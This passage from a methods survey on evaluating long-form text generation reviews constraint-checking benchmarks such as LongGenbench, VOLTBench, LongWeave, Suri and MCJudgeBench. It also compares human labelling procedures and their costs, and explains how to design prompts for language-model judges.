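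Benchmark designers can avoid many of these problems by choosing constraints that can be checked at a known place in the text. Wu and colleagues did this in *LongGenbench* with three types of instruction. In the skyscraper task, a single instruction requires a gym on the 34th floor, a range instruction requires a mall on floors 1 to 9, and a periodic instruction requires a garden on every tenth floor. The other tasks are to write a year's diary, a year's menus and a plan for a city of numbered blocks.

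Each prompt has five single instructions, one range instruction and one periodic instruction, drawn from templates with randomly chosen places. The script that generates the prompt therefore also produces the list of places to check. The shorter tasks, such as 52 weekly diary entries or descriptions of 100 floors, require about 16,000 tokens, and the longer ones about 32,000. The prompt also includes an instruction to begin every entry with a fixed marker, and a program later splits the text at these markers.

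Code finds the right passage, which gets harder as the text gets longer. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then gives the final verdict. It receives one entry and a simple question, such as whether the entry includes a small art gallery. Its answers matched human labels in all 300 cases that the researchers checked.

Wu and colleagues report three measures. The completion rate is the share of requested entries that the model wrote. STIC-1 (specific task instruction completion) is the share of checks passed among the written entries, and STIC-2 is the share passed among all requested entries. In their example, a model must describe a three-storey building with a coffee shop and a reception desk on floor 1 and a washroom on every floor. The model describes only two floors, with a coffee shop and a washroom on the first and a washroom on the second. The completion rate is 2/3. The model passes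 three of the four checks for the floors it described, so STIC-1 is 3/4. All three floors together have five checks, so STIC-2 is 3/5.

STIC-2 is the satisfaction rate defined earlier, and it is safer to quote than STIC-1. In the 32,000-token version, Phi-3.5-8x7B had the highest STIC-1, at 62.9%, but it wrote only 7.4% of the entries and its STIC-2 was 6.0%.

Some of the results were:

| Model | Version | Completion rate | STIC-1 | STIC-2 |
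|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16K | 97.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16K | 67.2% | 42.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16K | 79.3% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32K | 63.1% | 43.3% | 26.3% |
| Phi-3.5-8x7B | 32K | 7.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% |

GPT-4o mini had the best STIC-2 score at 16,000 tokens (33.4%), and Llama 3.1 70B had the best at 32,000 (26.3%). Models that finished nearly the whole document still missed about two-thirds of the specific requests. They did worst on periodic instructions, and accuracy declined once the text passed about 4,000 tokens.

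STIC-2 counts each place an instruction applies to, so instructions that cover many places weigh more. In a 100-floor building, the mall produces nine checks and the gardens, on floors 20 to 100, produce another nine. The five single-floor instructions produce one check each. A model that leaves out the mall therefore fails nine of the 23 checks for one mistake.

The checks also miss faults that any reader would notice. About 45% of the long outputs were very repetitive, and diaries set in San Francisco recorded warm weather into December. Neither fault affected the scores, because the checks cover only the places specified by the single, range and periodic instructions, even though the diary prompt also asks for weather updates.

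### Running the same prompt several times

LongGenbench results come from one output per prompt, but a model can write a very different text when given the same prompt again. VOLTBench, the benchmark in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, therefore runs each prompt five times and measures how much the length varies. On a story of 100 sections, the long-text model LongWriter-8B averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 2,866. One user could have received half as much text as another who made the same request.

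Low variation can be just as misleading. On the same task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the steadiest length of the nine models, with a standard deviation of 3.3 words, but it was also among the furthest from the target. It wrote two sections and about 176 words each time, against a target of about 20,000 words. The paper calls this "pseudo-stability" and also shows it on another benchmark, where a small model averaged 870 words for a 2,000-word target and 913 for a 16,000-word target. A report on stability should always give the average length and the target alongside the variation.

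The benchmark's accuracy measure has the opposite weakness, because it compares the target with the average length over all runs. If a model wrote 2,000 words in half its runs and 6,000 in the other half, its average would match a 4,000-word target even though every text missed it by 2,000 words. Checking each run separately and reporting the share that passes avoids both problems.

VOLTBench also ties constraints to particular sections. A section may have to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword or follow a given theme. A string search can check the first two, but checking a theme takes judgement. The longest task required 500 sections, 100 of them with a constraint. No model delivered more than 40 of those 100. Most models handled tasks of 5 to 50 sections, but two of the better ones produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

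This count treats a missing section the same as one that ignored its constraint. Missing sections probably explain much of the shortfall, since no model completed any task of more than 50 sections. Some models stopped early, and others skipped ahead, including one that went from chapter 10 straight to chapter 40. A program that checked only the last heading would have passed that text, so a check for the number of chapters needs to count the headings and confirm that their numbers run in order.

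The ceiling of 40 applies to models mostly from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may do much better. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), in which Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave 19 models short writing tasks with constraints on exact length, required words or sentence structure. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation, for example how many words to add or delete, and the model could revise up to eight times.

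GPT-5.6 Sol ended up meeting every constraint in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, averaged over the three kinds of task. Qwen3.7 Plus averaged 69.0%, with only 43.0% on exact length, and the weakest small model averaged 17.4%. The best current models can therefore almost always satisfy this kind of constraint in a short text when a program points out their mistakes. The old ceiling is a poor guide to what they can do, but these results don't show how many of 100 constraints they would meet across 500 sections in a single attempt.

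### Do checkable constraints resemble real requests?

The main objection to all these tests is that they measure what is easy to check. People rarely care how often the letter "e" appears in an essay or which letter begins section 212. Zhou and colleagues planned to make IFEval's instructions more relevant to real applications. In *WILDIFEVAL*, the most common constraints in real requests concerned what to include, avoid or focus on, and code can seldom check those with a fixed list of words.

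Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWeave*, reply that a task can be realistic and still have a known right answer if the designer starts with the answer. Their sales-report task shows how this works:

1. A script chooses some hidden facts, for instance that one salesperson did unusually badly.
2. It generates a table of sales that fits those facts.
3. It calculates conclusions from the table and pairs each with a question.
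4. The model receives the table and the questions and writes a report.
5. The evaluation compares the report with the conclusions from step 3.

The script produces both the questions, which serve as the constraints, and the conclusions, which serve as the targets, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a correct report should have contained. In six other tasks, models write a biography from a list of facts, write a news article, repair faulty code, build a dictionary with certain entries at set positions, simulate a simple machine step by step, and put shuffled paragraphs back in order. Target lengths range from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

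The best of 23 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 54.56% overall. It averaged 63.86% on the shortest outputs and 42.28% on the longest. The overall score averages seven tasks that use different measures, so it isn't a satisfaction rate. DeepSeek-R1's results were also very uneven across tasks, with 90.73% on reordering paragraphs and 19.60% on simulating the machine. Where a task has several measures, the researchers combine them with the harmonic mean, which stays low if any measure is low. An article with 90% of the required facts and 10% of the required style scores 18%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%.

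The reply is only partly convincing, because the realistic tasks are largely the ones that code can't score. Code alone scores the dictionary, machine and paragraph tasks, and few people ask for a dictionary of 32-character keys. The biography, sales report and news article tasks are much closer to real requests, and all three depend on a model judge, usually Qwen2.5-72B. The style part of the code-repair task also depends on a model judge, although Flake8, a standard program, can check it.

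A known target makes the judge's work easier when the target is a fact. Xiao and colleagues had six different judges score one model's biographies, and the results stayed between 57.88% and 60.66%. The judges agreed less on the news task, in which the model receives statements that break Associated Press style, such as "I have 7 apples", and has to use them in an article in the correct form, with "seven". The same model's news score was 10.4% with o3-mini as the judge and 28.88% with GPT-4o. On code repair, switching from the usual judge to a smaller model from the same family cut the score from 46.76% to 0.76%. The model's total score stayed between 30.14% and 31.75% with four of the six judges, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, so their disagreement about news was not visible in the total.

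The choice of judge may also have affected the ranking. Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the judge, had the highest news score of the 23 models, 31.76%. DeepSeek-R1 was close behind at 30.56%, so Qwen's lead calls for caution but isn't evidence of bias.

Wu and colleagues defend simple constraints in a different way, arguing that a model that fails explicit requirements will probably fail subtler ones too. That is plausible, but their experiments contain only explicit requirements, and the argument doesn't show that a model that meets explicit requirements will also meet subtler ones. A model that puts every gym on the right floor may still be unable to darken a story's mood. The gap between explicit and subtler requirements is widest in creative writing, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers few creative tasks.

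Starting from the answer is also possible only when designing a test. The lighthouse teacher already has an instruction and wants to know whether one story meets it. She can still borrow a simpler idea from these benchmarks and ask for headings in the form "Chapter 1" and dates in the form "3 March". This doesn't harm the story and prevents most of the errors in the table of headings and dates, but she will still need a reader to check the keeper's silence and the darkening mood.

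## Having people read and label long texts

Three of the ten lighthouse questions can be checked with code, and readers answer the other seven. Their answers also serve as the gold labels for scoring model judges, so if the readers are wrong, a judge that answers correctly is marked wrong.

### A labelling procedure

Readers should pass a test before they start, to keep out people who label without reading. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) showed candidates clauses from summaries of short stories and asked whether the story supported each one. They had made half of the clauses false by adding a negation or swapping a name. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, got 62% right, when guessing would give 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%. The accepted lighthouse story and its faulty copies could serve as the same kind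 of test.

The readers then label a few borderline texts and discuss every label they disagree on. Suppose the narrator reports that the keeper "told us to go home", with no quotation marks in the story itself. Some readers will count that as speech and others won't. Without training, each reader decides alone, and the resulting disagreement looks like carelessness.

For the real labelling, each reader goes through the whole story and highlights the passage that decides each question. This makes it harder to answer from a general impression, and it shows later where two readers disagreed. But if the keeper never speaks, there is no deciding passage to highlight, and the best a reader can do is mark near misses, such as a nod. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) asked people who had read a novel to check a model's summary of it and support their judgements with quotations from the book.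 The quotations covered every part of the reader's reasoning only 51.6% of the time. One reader remarked that an accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

Readers label each constraint separately, because in a single mark for the whole story, good prose can make up for a broken constraint, such as a keeper who talks when the instructions forbid it. Readers work independently, since those who see each other's labels may copy them. They also don't know which model wrote the text.

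Finally, an adjudicator who didn't label the text settles the disagreements. This prevents an arbitrary choice between two labels, but the agreement statistics have to be calculated from the labels before adjudication. The adjudicator should read the story too, because Kim and colleagues found that the quoted evidence often gave too little context for anyone who hadn't read the book.

### Suri: ten constraints and 4,000 words

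*Suri*, by Pham and colleagues, applies much of this procedure to long texts with many constraints. The dataset has about 20,000 texts by human writers, taken from fan fiction, books and web pages and cut to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. Asking people to write detailed instructions for so many long texts would have been expensive, so the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write an instruction that could have produced each text, with a main goal and about ten constraints.

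If the method works, each human text should satisfy its own instruction. Three freelancers checked this on 30 texts, highlighting the passages that supported each constraint. On average, they found about 87% of the constraints fully satisfied and the rest partially satisfied. The 87% figure is a useful ceiling for the results that follow.

Pham and colleagues then trained two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B. They trained Suri-SFT on the instructions and their texts. For Suri-I-ORPO, they also used corrupted instructions, in which GPT-4 Turbo had altered the constraints so that the text no longer met them. Readers labelled outputs for 30 test instructions, which had 321 constraints in all. The outputs averaged 4,000 words, and each took 20 to 25 minutes to label.

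The readers found that Suri-SFT fully met 67% of its constraints, partly met 17% and missed 16%. The results for Suri-I-ORPO were nearly the same, at 68%, 16% and 16%.

The readers hardly agreed with each other. In the appendix, Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works for any number of readers, is 0.1 for the human-written texts, 0.0 for Suri-SFT and 0.2 for Suri-I-ORPO. An alpha of zero means that the readers agreed about as often as they would have by labeling at random. For Suri-SFT, two people who assigned the three labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 50% of constraints. Lee and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, reached kappas above 0.8 on tasks not chosen for length.

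Pham and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the length of the outputs, which made the narrative hard to follow at times. The annotators may also have rushed. Reading 4,000 words silently at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes about 17 minutes, which leaves three to eight minutes to find evidence for ten constraints and label them. The "partially satisfied" label also caused disagreement. Of the disagreements about Suri-SFT, 52% were between "satisfied" and "partially satisfied", as were 60% of those about Suri-I-ORPO. Disagreements between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" made up 24% and 6%, respectively.

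An average can be accurate even when labelers often disagree, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. So 67% may be roughly right as an overall rate, even if nobody can say with confidence which constraints make up that 67%. The near-tie between the models is less reliable, because when labels depend only weakly on the text, any two models will score about the same, which could hide a real difference.

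The readers did see a difference when they compared the two models' outputs side by side, one constraint at a time. They preferred Suri-I-ORPO 72% of the time for how coherently it worked the constraint into the text, 73% for how informative it was about the constraint and 67% for enjoyment. These percentages measure preference, not how often the outputs satisfied the constraints. Alpha was again close to zero, so the readers often disagreed on individual comparisons, even though they leaned towards the same model overall. They commented that Suri-SFT's texts repeated ideas, had confusing plots and often lacked a proper ending, which helps explain the preference.

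### Testing the Suri result on model judges

Pham and colleagues also had three models from 2024 judge the Suri-SFT outputs one constraint at a time, and compared the models' verdicts with the majority human verdict.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the human majority | 39% | 24% | 13% |
| Satisfied against partially satisfied | 22% | 63% | 1% |
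| Partially satisfied against not satisfied | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Satisfied against not satisfied | 16% | 7% | 45% |
| Judge refused to answer | 0% | 0% | 39% |

*Suri* concluded that model judges are unreliable for this task. A judge that always answered "satisfied" might have matched about 67% of the labels, though the figure could differ because 67% is an average over readers, not the share of majority verdicts. All three judges in *Suri* did much worse than this baseline. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) includes a similar baseline in its own test of judges, and two open models, Vicuna and Zephyr, scored close to it.

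Claude and GPT-4o failed in different ways. Most of Claude's mismatches, 63 percentage points, were between full and partial satisfaction. The readers chose "partially satisfied" for only about 17% of constraints. If the majority labels had similar proportions, then in at least 46 of those 63 points the readers answered "satisfied" and Claude answered "partially satisfied". Claude was probably applying a stricter standard for full satisfaction, which the readers also disagreed about among themselves. If "satisfied" and "partially satisfied" count as one label, Claude's agreement rises to 87%, against about 84% for a judge that always says yes. GPT-4o reaches only 61%, so a stricter standard for full satisfaction can't explain most of its errors.

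Gemini's score combines wrong answers with refusals. It refused 39% of the time, even with its safety filters off. Of the verdicts it gave, 21% matched the readers' verdicts, and most of the rest directly contradicted them. Refusals are failures for anyone who needs a verdict, but they aren't evidence that Gemini misread the text.

The small sample doesn't explain the low scores. Even if each of the 30 texts counted as a single observation, GPT-4o's 39% would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the upper end would be about 56%, still below 67%. But all 30 texts came from one small model, so the result may not hold for texts from other models.

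The gold labels are a bigger problem, because they come from readers who barely agreed with each other and are therefore a poor standard. *Suri* also reports the number of readers inconsistently, giving three in the comparison with judges but two in the main evaluation of the outputs, where a disagreement would leave no majority.

Two later studies tested newer judges, but neither repeated the comparison on 321 constraints. In *Frankentext*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against those of three readers on 30 stories of about 500 words each. The judge decided only whether each story was coherent and fitted its writing prompt. Chen and colleagues tested 2026 judges on outputs averaging over 9,000 tokens, but their six datasets don't include *Suri*, and most concern quality or preference. The *Suri* percentages should therefore be read as results for three 2024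 models, not for judges in general.

### Do smaller units and partial reading help?

In *LongEval*, readers checked summaries of about 200 words against stories of about 5,000 words or biomedical articles of about 3,000. Each clause of a summary was therefore much like a constraint, because it was a short statement to test against a long text.

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries. In one, three readers each scored the whole summary for how faithful it was to the source. In the other, three readers marked each clause as faithful or not, and each reader's score was the share of clauses marked faithful. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between readers' scores averaged 14.0 for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses. For the story summaries, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

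Part of this gain comes from averaging many yes-or-no answers, which evens out individual slips. Different people also did the two kinds of judging. But the readers agreed well on single clauses too. All three gave the same answer for 82% of the clauses about stories (a kappa of 0.74) and 74% of those about biomedical articles (0.53).

*FABLES* took the same approach to whole novels. GPT-4 divided 130 summaries of 26 recent books into 3,158 claims, and readers marked each as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues hired only people who had already read them for pleasure. They found a second reader for two of the books, and the two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. Individual readers were also consistent. In five books, 46 claims from the first summary a reader checked reappeared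 in different words in the last one, and the reader gave the same label every time.

So people can agree about details of a very long text when the question is narrow and they know the text well. *Suri* also used separate questions, but its readers agreed little, so separating the questions isn't enough. Its constraints were often about tone or style, whereas the summary claims were mostly about events and characters. The *FABLES* readers had also finished the book before they saw any claims. These differences might explain the gap, but no experiment in these studies tested them separately.

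Asking readers for fewer judgements saves less time than it seems to. Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries similarly to judging all the clauses, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of how well two rankings match) of 0.78 to 0.89. The standard deviation between readers rose by 30% to 40%, and readers still needed to know the whole source. Likewise, labelling five lighthouse constraints instead of ten hardly shortens the job if readers spend most of their time reading the story.

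Reading only part of the text saves time, but it is safe only for some constraints. A reader can check the brother's debt from chapters 1 and 2. But if the keeper speaks only once, a reader who picks five of the ten chapters at random will miss it half the time. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), the researchers checked a model's comments on stories of 20 and 100 pages by reading only the relevant part of each story. This is a reasonable way to check whether a comment is right, but it can't show what the model overlooked.

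Highlighting likely passages for readers in advance didn't help much either. In another *LongEval* experiment, readers detected 93% of planted errors without highlights and 92% with them. The highlights sped up the first few answers, when the source was still unfamiliar, but the advantage faded. Most of the five readers who answered a questionnaire said the highlights couldn't replace reading the whole source.

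### The cost of labelling 500 texts

Having three readers each label the same 500 outputs, similar to those in *Suri*, would require 1,500 readings. At 20 to 25 minutes each, these would take 500 to 625 hours and cost $8,000 to $10,000 at the $16 an hour that Pham and colleagues paid. The *Suri* appendix also mentions about 15 hours for 30 texts, and at that pace the readings would cost about $12,000.

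Adjudicating disagreements between readers costs extra. At the *Suri* average of 10.7 constraints per text, there would be about 5,350 constraints. If all three readers agree on 80% of them, an adjudicator would have to settle the other 1,070. At three minutes each, that would take about 54 hours and cost another $860, assuming the adjudicator already knows the texts.

| Plan for 500 texts | Readings | Hours | Cost before adjudication |
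|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers for every text | 1,500 | 500–625 | $8,000–$10,000 |
| Two readers for every text | 1,000 | 333–417 | $5,300–$6,700 |
| One reader for every text, two more for 50 texts | 600 | 200–250 | $3,200–$4,000 |

The cheapest plan is to have a second reader label only a small sample, as in *FABLES*, where 115 of the 3,158 claims had a second reader. This gives an estimate of how reliable the labels are but doesn't correct most of the mistakes. Calling in a third reader only when two disagree saves less money than it seems to. If two readers agree on 90% of constraints and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every constraint in only 35% of texts with ten constraints (0.9¹⁰). The other 65% still need a third reader, at least for the disputed constraints.

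*FABLES* cost about $5,200, or $40 per summary, and each reader spent about 11 hours on the five summaries of one novel, not counting the time spent reading the novel itself. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert annotation of 640 long reports, or $3.53 per report, but the experts scored the reports instead of checking a list of constraints. Expense probably explains why many researchers skip human evaluation. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation. Of the 44 papers that did, only 12 reported how much their readers agreed.

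With three readers, each would have 167 to 208 hours of work, more than four weeks full-time. Quality can slip over such a period. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, mostly in seven batches of 500. The students had trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements between two rounds. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that doesn't penalise lopsided labels, still fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, a decline that can't be seen in the overall figure of 0.76. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, a sign that they may have been labelling without paying attention.

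Agreement depended more on how close together in time the students labelled a tweet than on how fast they worked. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches were more spread out, partly because of coursework, so it's hard to separate the effect of delay from that of tiredness. Students who labelled at the same time may also have been in the same room, so the 0.98 may not reflect careful reading alone.

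*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), however, found that the accuracy of long-term crowdworkers fell by only 1.5% on average over their time on a task. Those workers could stop whenever they liked, and they did short jobs such as describing images. Neither study involved 4,000-word texts. It still makes sense to report agreement for each batch and to slip a few early texts back in near the end, which adds little work and would reveal whether a reader's standards have drifted.

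### When disagreement is an error and when the constraint is ambiguous

Suppose one reader passes a story on the constraint that the keeper stays silent, and another fails it, highlighting the keeper's words "Get back from the rocks!" in chapter 9. The adjudicator shows the line to the first reader. If she says she missed it, she made an error, and the story fails. If she says that the keeper shouts only in the narrator's dream, and that dreams shouldn't count, both readers have read the story correctly. The definition of a pass then needs another sentence saying whether dreams count, and every story with a dream in it needs to be checked again.

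When there are too many disagreements to discuss one by one, their pattern can help separate errors from ambiguity. Errors tend to be scattered across constraints and may become more common late in the work, while ambiguity is concentrated in particular constraints or labels. In the tweet study, 1,448 of the pairwise disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", and the next most common pair had 420. Abdulmumin and colleagues partly attribute this to indirect and ironic phrasing in Setswana political comment, an ambiguity that more careful labelling wouldn't remove. But the same confusion grew in the later batches, so disagreement over a real ambiguity can also increase as readers tire.

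Overall agreement is a poor measure of reliability when violations are rare. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), two people read 36 complete stories and checked each for 19 types of error, making 684 decisions. They agreed on 98.4% of them, mostly because both found nothing. Both reported an error in seven cases, and only one did in another 11. Kappa was 0.55. Positive agreement, which ignores the cases where both found nothing, was 2 × 7 / (2 × 7 + 11), or 56%. Positive agreement is the most relevant figure for the keeper's silence because it shows whether two readers find the same violations.

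Majority voting can also go wrong on "never" constraints. Suppose each of three readers independently has a 70% chance of noticing the keeper's one line. At least two of them will notice it 78% of the time, but at least one will notice it 97% of the time. If one reader can point to a spoken line, the other two shouldn't outvote that reader. The same goes for a "somewhere" constraint when one reader has found the debt and the others haven't. The adjudicator only has to confirm that the reader understood the highlighted passage correctly.

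Readers cannot judge from a single passage whether a story's mood darkens steadily. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people marked the stages of each story's plot before evaluating it, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. The researchers found that the disagreements often came from different but valid readings of the same text. A two-to-one vote would record one of those readings as fact and discard the other. If a teacher requested the story, she can decide what she meant by "steadily". Benchmark users have nobody to ask, so it is more honest to keep all three labels and report the split.

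## Asking a language model whether each constraint is met

A model judge can read a 4,000-word story in seconds, so it can check hundreds of texts, more than most projects could afford to have people read. Its verdicts depend heavily on the prompt. The prompt's writer must decide whether to ask about one constraint or several, which labels the judge may use, and whether it must give reasons and quotations.

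### A sample prompt

This prompt covers question 5 on the lighthouse list. It assumes the teacher has ruled that dreams and reported speech count as speech.

```
Check one requirement in the story below. Ignore everything
else about the story, including how well it is written.

REQUIREMENT
The lighthouse keeper never speaks.

When a language model checks whether a character stays silent throughout a story, its prompt can define what breaks the constraint. Any word he says aloud breaks it, whether in a scene, a memory or a dream, and so does reported speech such as "he told us to go home". Nods, gestures and written notes do not. The prompt can also mention that the story may call him "the old man".

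STEPS
1. Copy out every passage where he speaks or might be speaking,
   word for word, with its chapter number.
2. After each passage, explain in one sentence whether it
   breaks the requirement.
3. End with one word on its own line:
   MET     no passage breaks the requirement
   BROKEN  at least one passage breaks it
   UNSURE  the rules above do not settle a passage

INSTRUCTION GIVEN TO THE WRITER
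[full instruction]

STORY
[full story]
```

The judge gives its verdict last because a language model writes its answer in order, so a verdict written first can't draw on passages copied out later. A program can then search the story for each quotation and flag any that the judge made up. But an empty list doesn't prove that the keeper is silent. For a "somewhere" constraint such as the brother's debt, the prompt should ask for one passage that mentions it and treat the constraint as unmet if the judge can't find one. A person reviews the stories marked UNSURE.

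### One constraint per call or several

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of asking on chat responses, with and without the judge giving reasons before its verdict. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met constraints and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing gives 50%.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |
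| One constraint, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| All constraints, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| All constraints, verdict only | 63.4% | 61.0% |

Judging each constraint in a separate call did better than judging the whole checklist in one call by 7 to 12 points, but the choice of test items favoured separate calls. Four models had first judged each whole checklist in one call, and Pan and colleagues kept only the items on which the four disagreed. These items had therefore already caused trouble in whole-checklist calls, so the gap is probably smaller on an ordinary set of constraints.

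Results on longer outputs were more mixed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and coding-agent transcripts averaging 49,400 tokens. A coding agent is a model that works on software by running tools, and its transcript records every step. To test batching, they used a fixed fifth of their 2,458 human-labelled checklist items and put two to five items in each call. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy five of the six judges gained or lost compared with checking one item per call.

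| Judge | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 4 per call | Transcripts, 2 per call | Transcripts, 4 per call | Transcripts, 5 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −1.5 | −9.5 | −15.4 | −21.7 |

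Batching hurt the judge's performance only slightly on the reports but a great deal on the transcripts. Peng and colleagues say this is because evidence in the transcripts is scattered across tool calls, edits, failures and repairs, so a judge has to search the same long record for several things at once.

The smaller differences in the transcript columns may be noise. Only 145 of the 843 transcript items in the full set were violations, so a fifth of the items would contain about 29 violations, spread over four categories. In a category with seven violations, one extra miss lowers the overall score by about 1.8 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three items per call but lost points with two and with four. Losses of 20 or 30 points are too large to be noise of this kind.

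A lighthouse story of 4,000 words is about 6,000 tokens, close to the length of the reports. Asking about the debt and the keeper's presence in one call would probably be safe. The keeper's silence should have its own call, because the judge has to check it in every scene. Asking all seven questions not handled by code separately means sending each story seven times. For 500 stories, that is about 21 million input tokens, instead of 3 million with one call per story.

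### Two labels, three or four

The simplest scheme has two labels, met and not met. Adding a third label, for constraints that are partly met, seems to lower agreement with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports, three judges had a macro-F1 against human annotations of 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. For each label,

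F1 = 2 × (times judge and gold both use it) / (times the judge uses it + times gold uses it),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. Part of the drop in *ResearchRubrics* comes from the measure itself. If all labels are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so a judge's score would fall to some extent even if it read just as well.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) also found higher macro-F1 with two labels than with three, for all three of its judges, on 3,695 verdicts. The judges used three labels, and the researchers then merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied". A judge can therefore keep the "partially satisfied" label in its raw answers to help people find borderline cases, while the headline score uses two labels.

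A third label can also separate two kinds of failure. The judges in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, could mark an unmet criterion as unsatisfied or contradicted. Pairs of verdicts on the same item matched 94.1% of the time with two labels and 92.3% with three, a much smaller drop. These figures measure agreement between judges, though, and the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

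Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, use four labels in their benchmark GAMUT, which tests whether long answers include the facts they should: meets, partially meets, missing and contradicts. They separate the last two because an answer that leaves out a fact does less harm than one that gets it wrong. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each label, in that order, the score for a group of checks is

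(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

An answer that meets nine checks and omits the tenth scores 0.90. One that meets nine and contradicts the tenth scores 7/11, or 0.64.

In the lighthouse story, these labels fit the debt well. The story can state it, hint at money trouble, never mention it, or have the narrator insist that the brother never borrowed money. The labels don't fit the keeper's silence, because a story can't leave out a silence the way it can leave out a debt. The labels can differ between questions, as long as each question uses the same labels for every story.

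### Reasons, quotations and wording

In the *RubricEval* comparison, having judges give reasons before their verdicts added 7 to 9 points in every setting and brought different judges' results closer together. When three judges scored one model's responses with all constraints in one call and no reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the constraints as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. With a separate call for each constraint and reasons given first, the results ranged from 62% to 74%. A 12-point spread on identical texts could still change which model looks better if different studies use different judges.

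The benefit of quotations is harder to measure. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) introduces RULERS, a method that makes the judge cite evidence for every decision. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), RULERS also locks the wording of the criteria and adjusts the scores to match human ones, so its results can't be credited to quotation alone. Quotations are useful in practice because they let someone check the judge's work quickly.

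Stricter wording in the judge's prompt has no consistent effect. When Peng and colleagues used a prompt that demanded explicit and complete satisfaction, Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding transcripts rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. *ReIFE* (2024), which tested judgments of whole responses rather than single constraints, reached a similar conclusion from 25 models, 15 ways of judging and four human-labelled datasets. Better procedures helped weaker models more, and results differed between datasets. A prompt that worked for someone else's judge therefore needs to be tested again.

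That test needs human labels, because judges can all misinterpret a rule in the same way even after it has been clarified. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the criteria made judges agree more with one another on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings.

### MCJudgeBench: 653 constraints, one at a time

*MCJudgeBench* tests how well judges can tell whether a response meets each constraint. Lee and colleagues drew its 141 instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench, a benchmark whose constraints often depend on one another. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one response to each instruction, because a stronger model would have broken too few constraints to make a useful test. Human annotators labelled all 653 constraints "yes", "partial" or "no".

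To test stability, the researchers also needed rewritten responses with exactly the same correct labels. GPT-5 mini produced two candidates for each response, one with local wording changes and one that reordered the content. Annotators kept 201 of the 282 candidates. Many of the others failed because the original response, such as a floor plan drawn in typed characters, could not be reworded or reordered.

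Seven models acted as judges. Each received the instruction, the response and all the constraints in one call and returned a label for each constraint. Some ran both with and without reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before it answers. In the table, accuracy is the share of labels that matched the gold labels, and the last column is the share of constraints whose label changed at least once across five runs on the same input.

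| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 85.5% | 0.52 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 83.6% | 0.57 | 14.8% |
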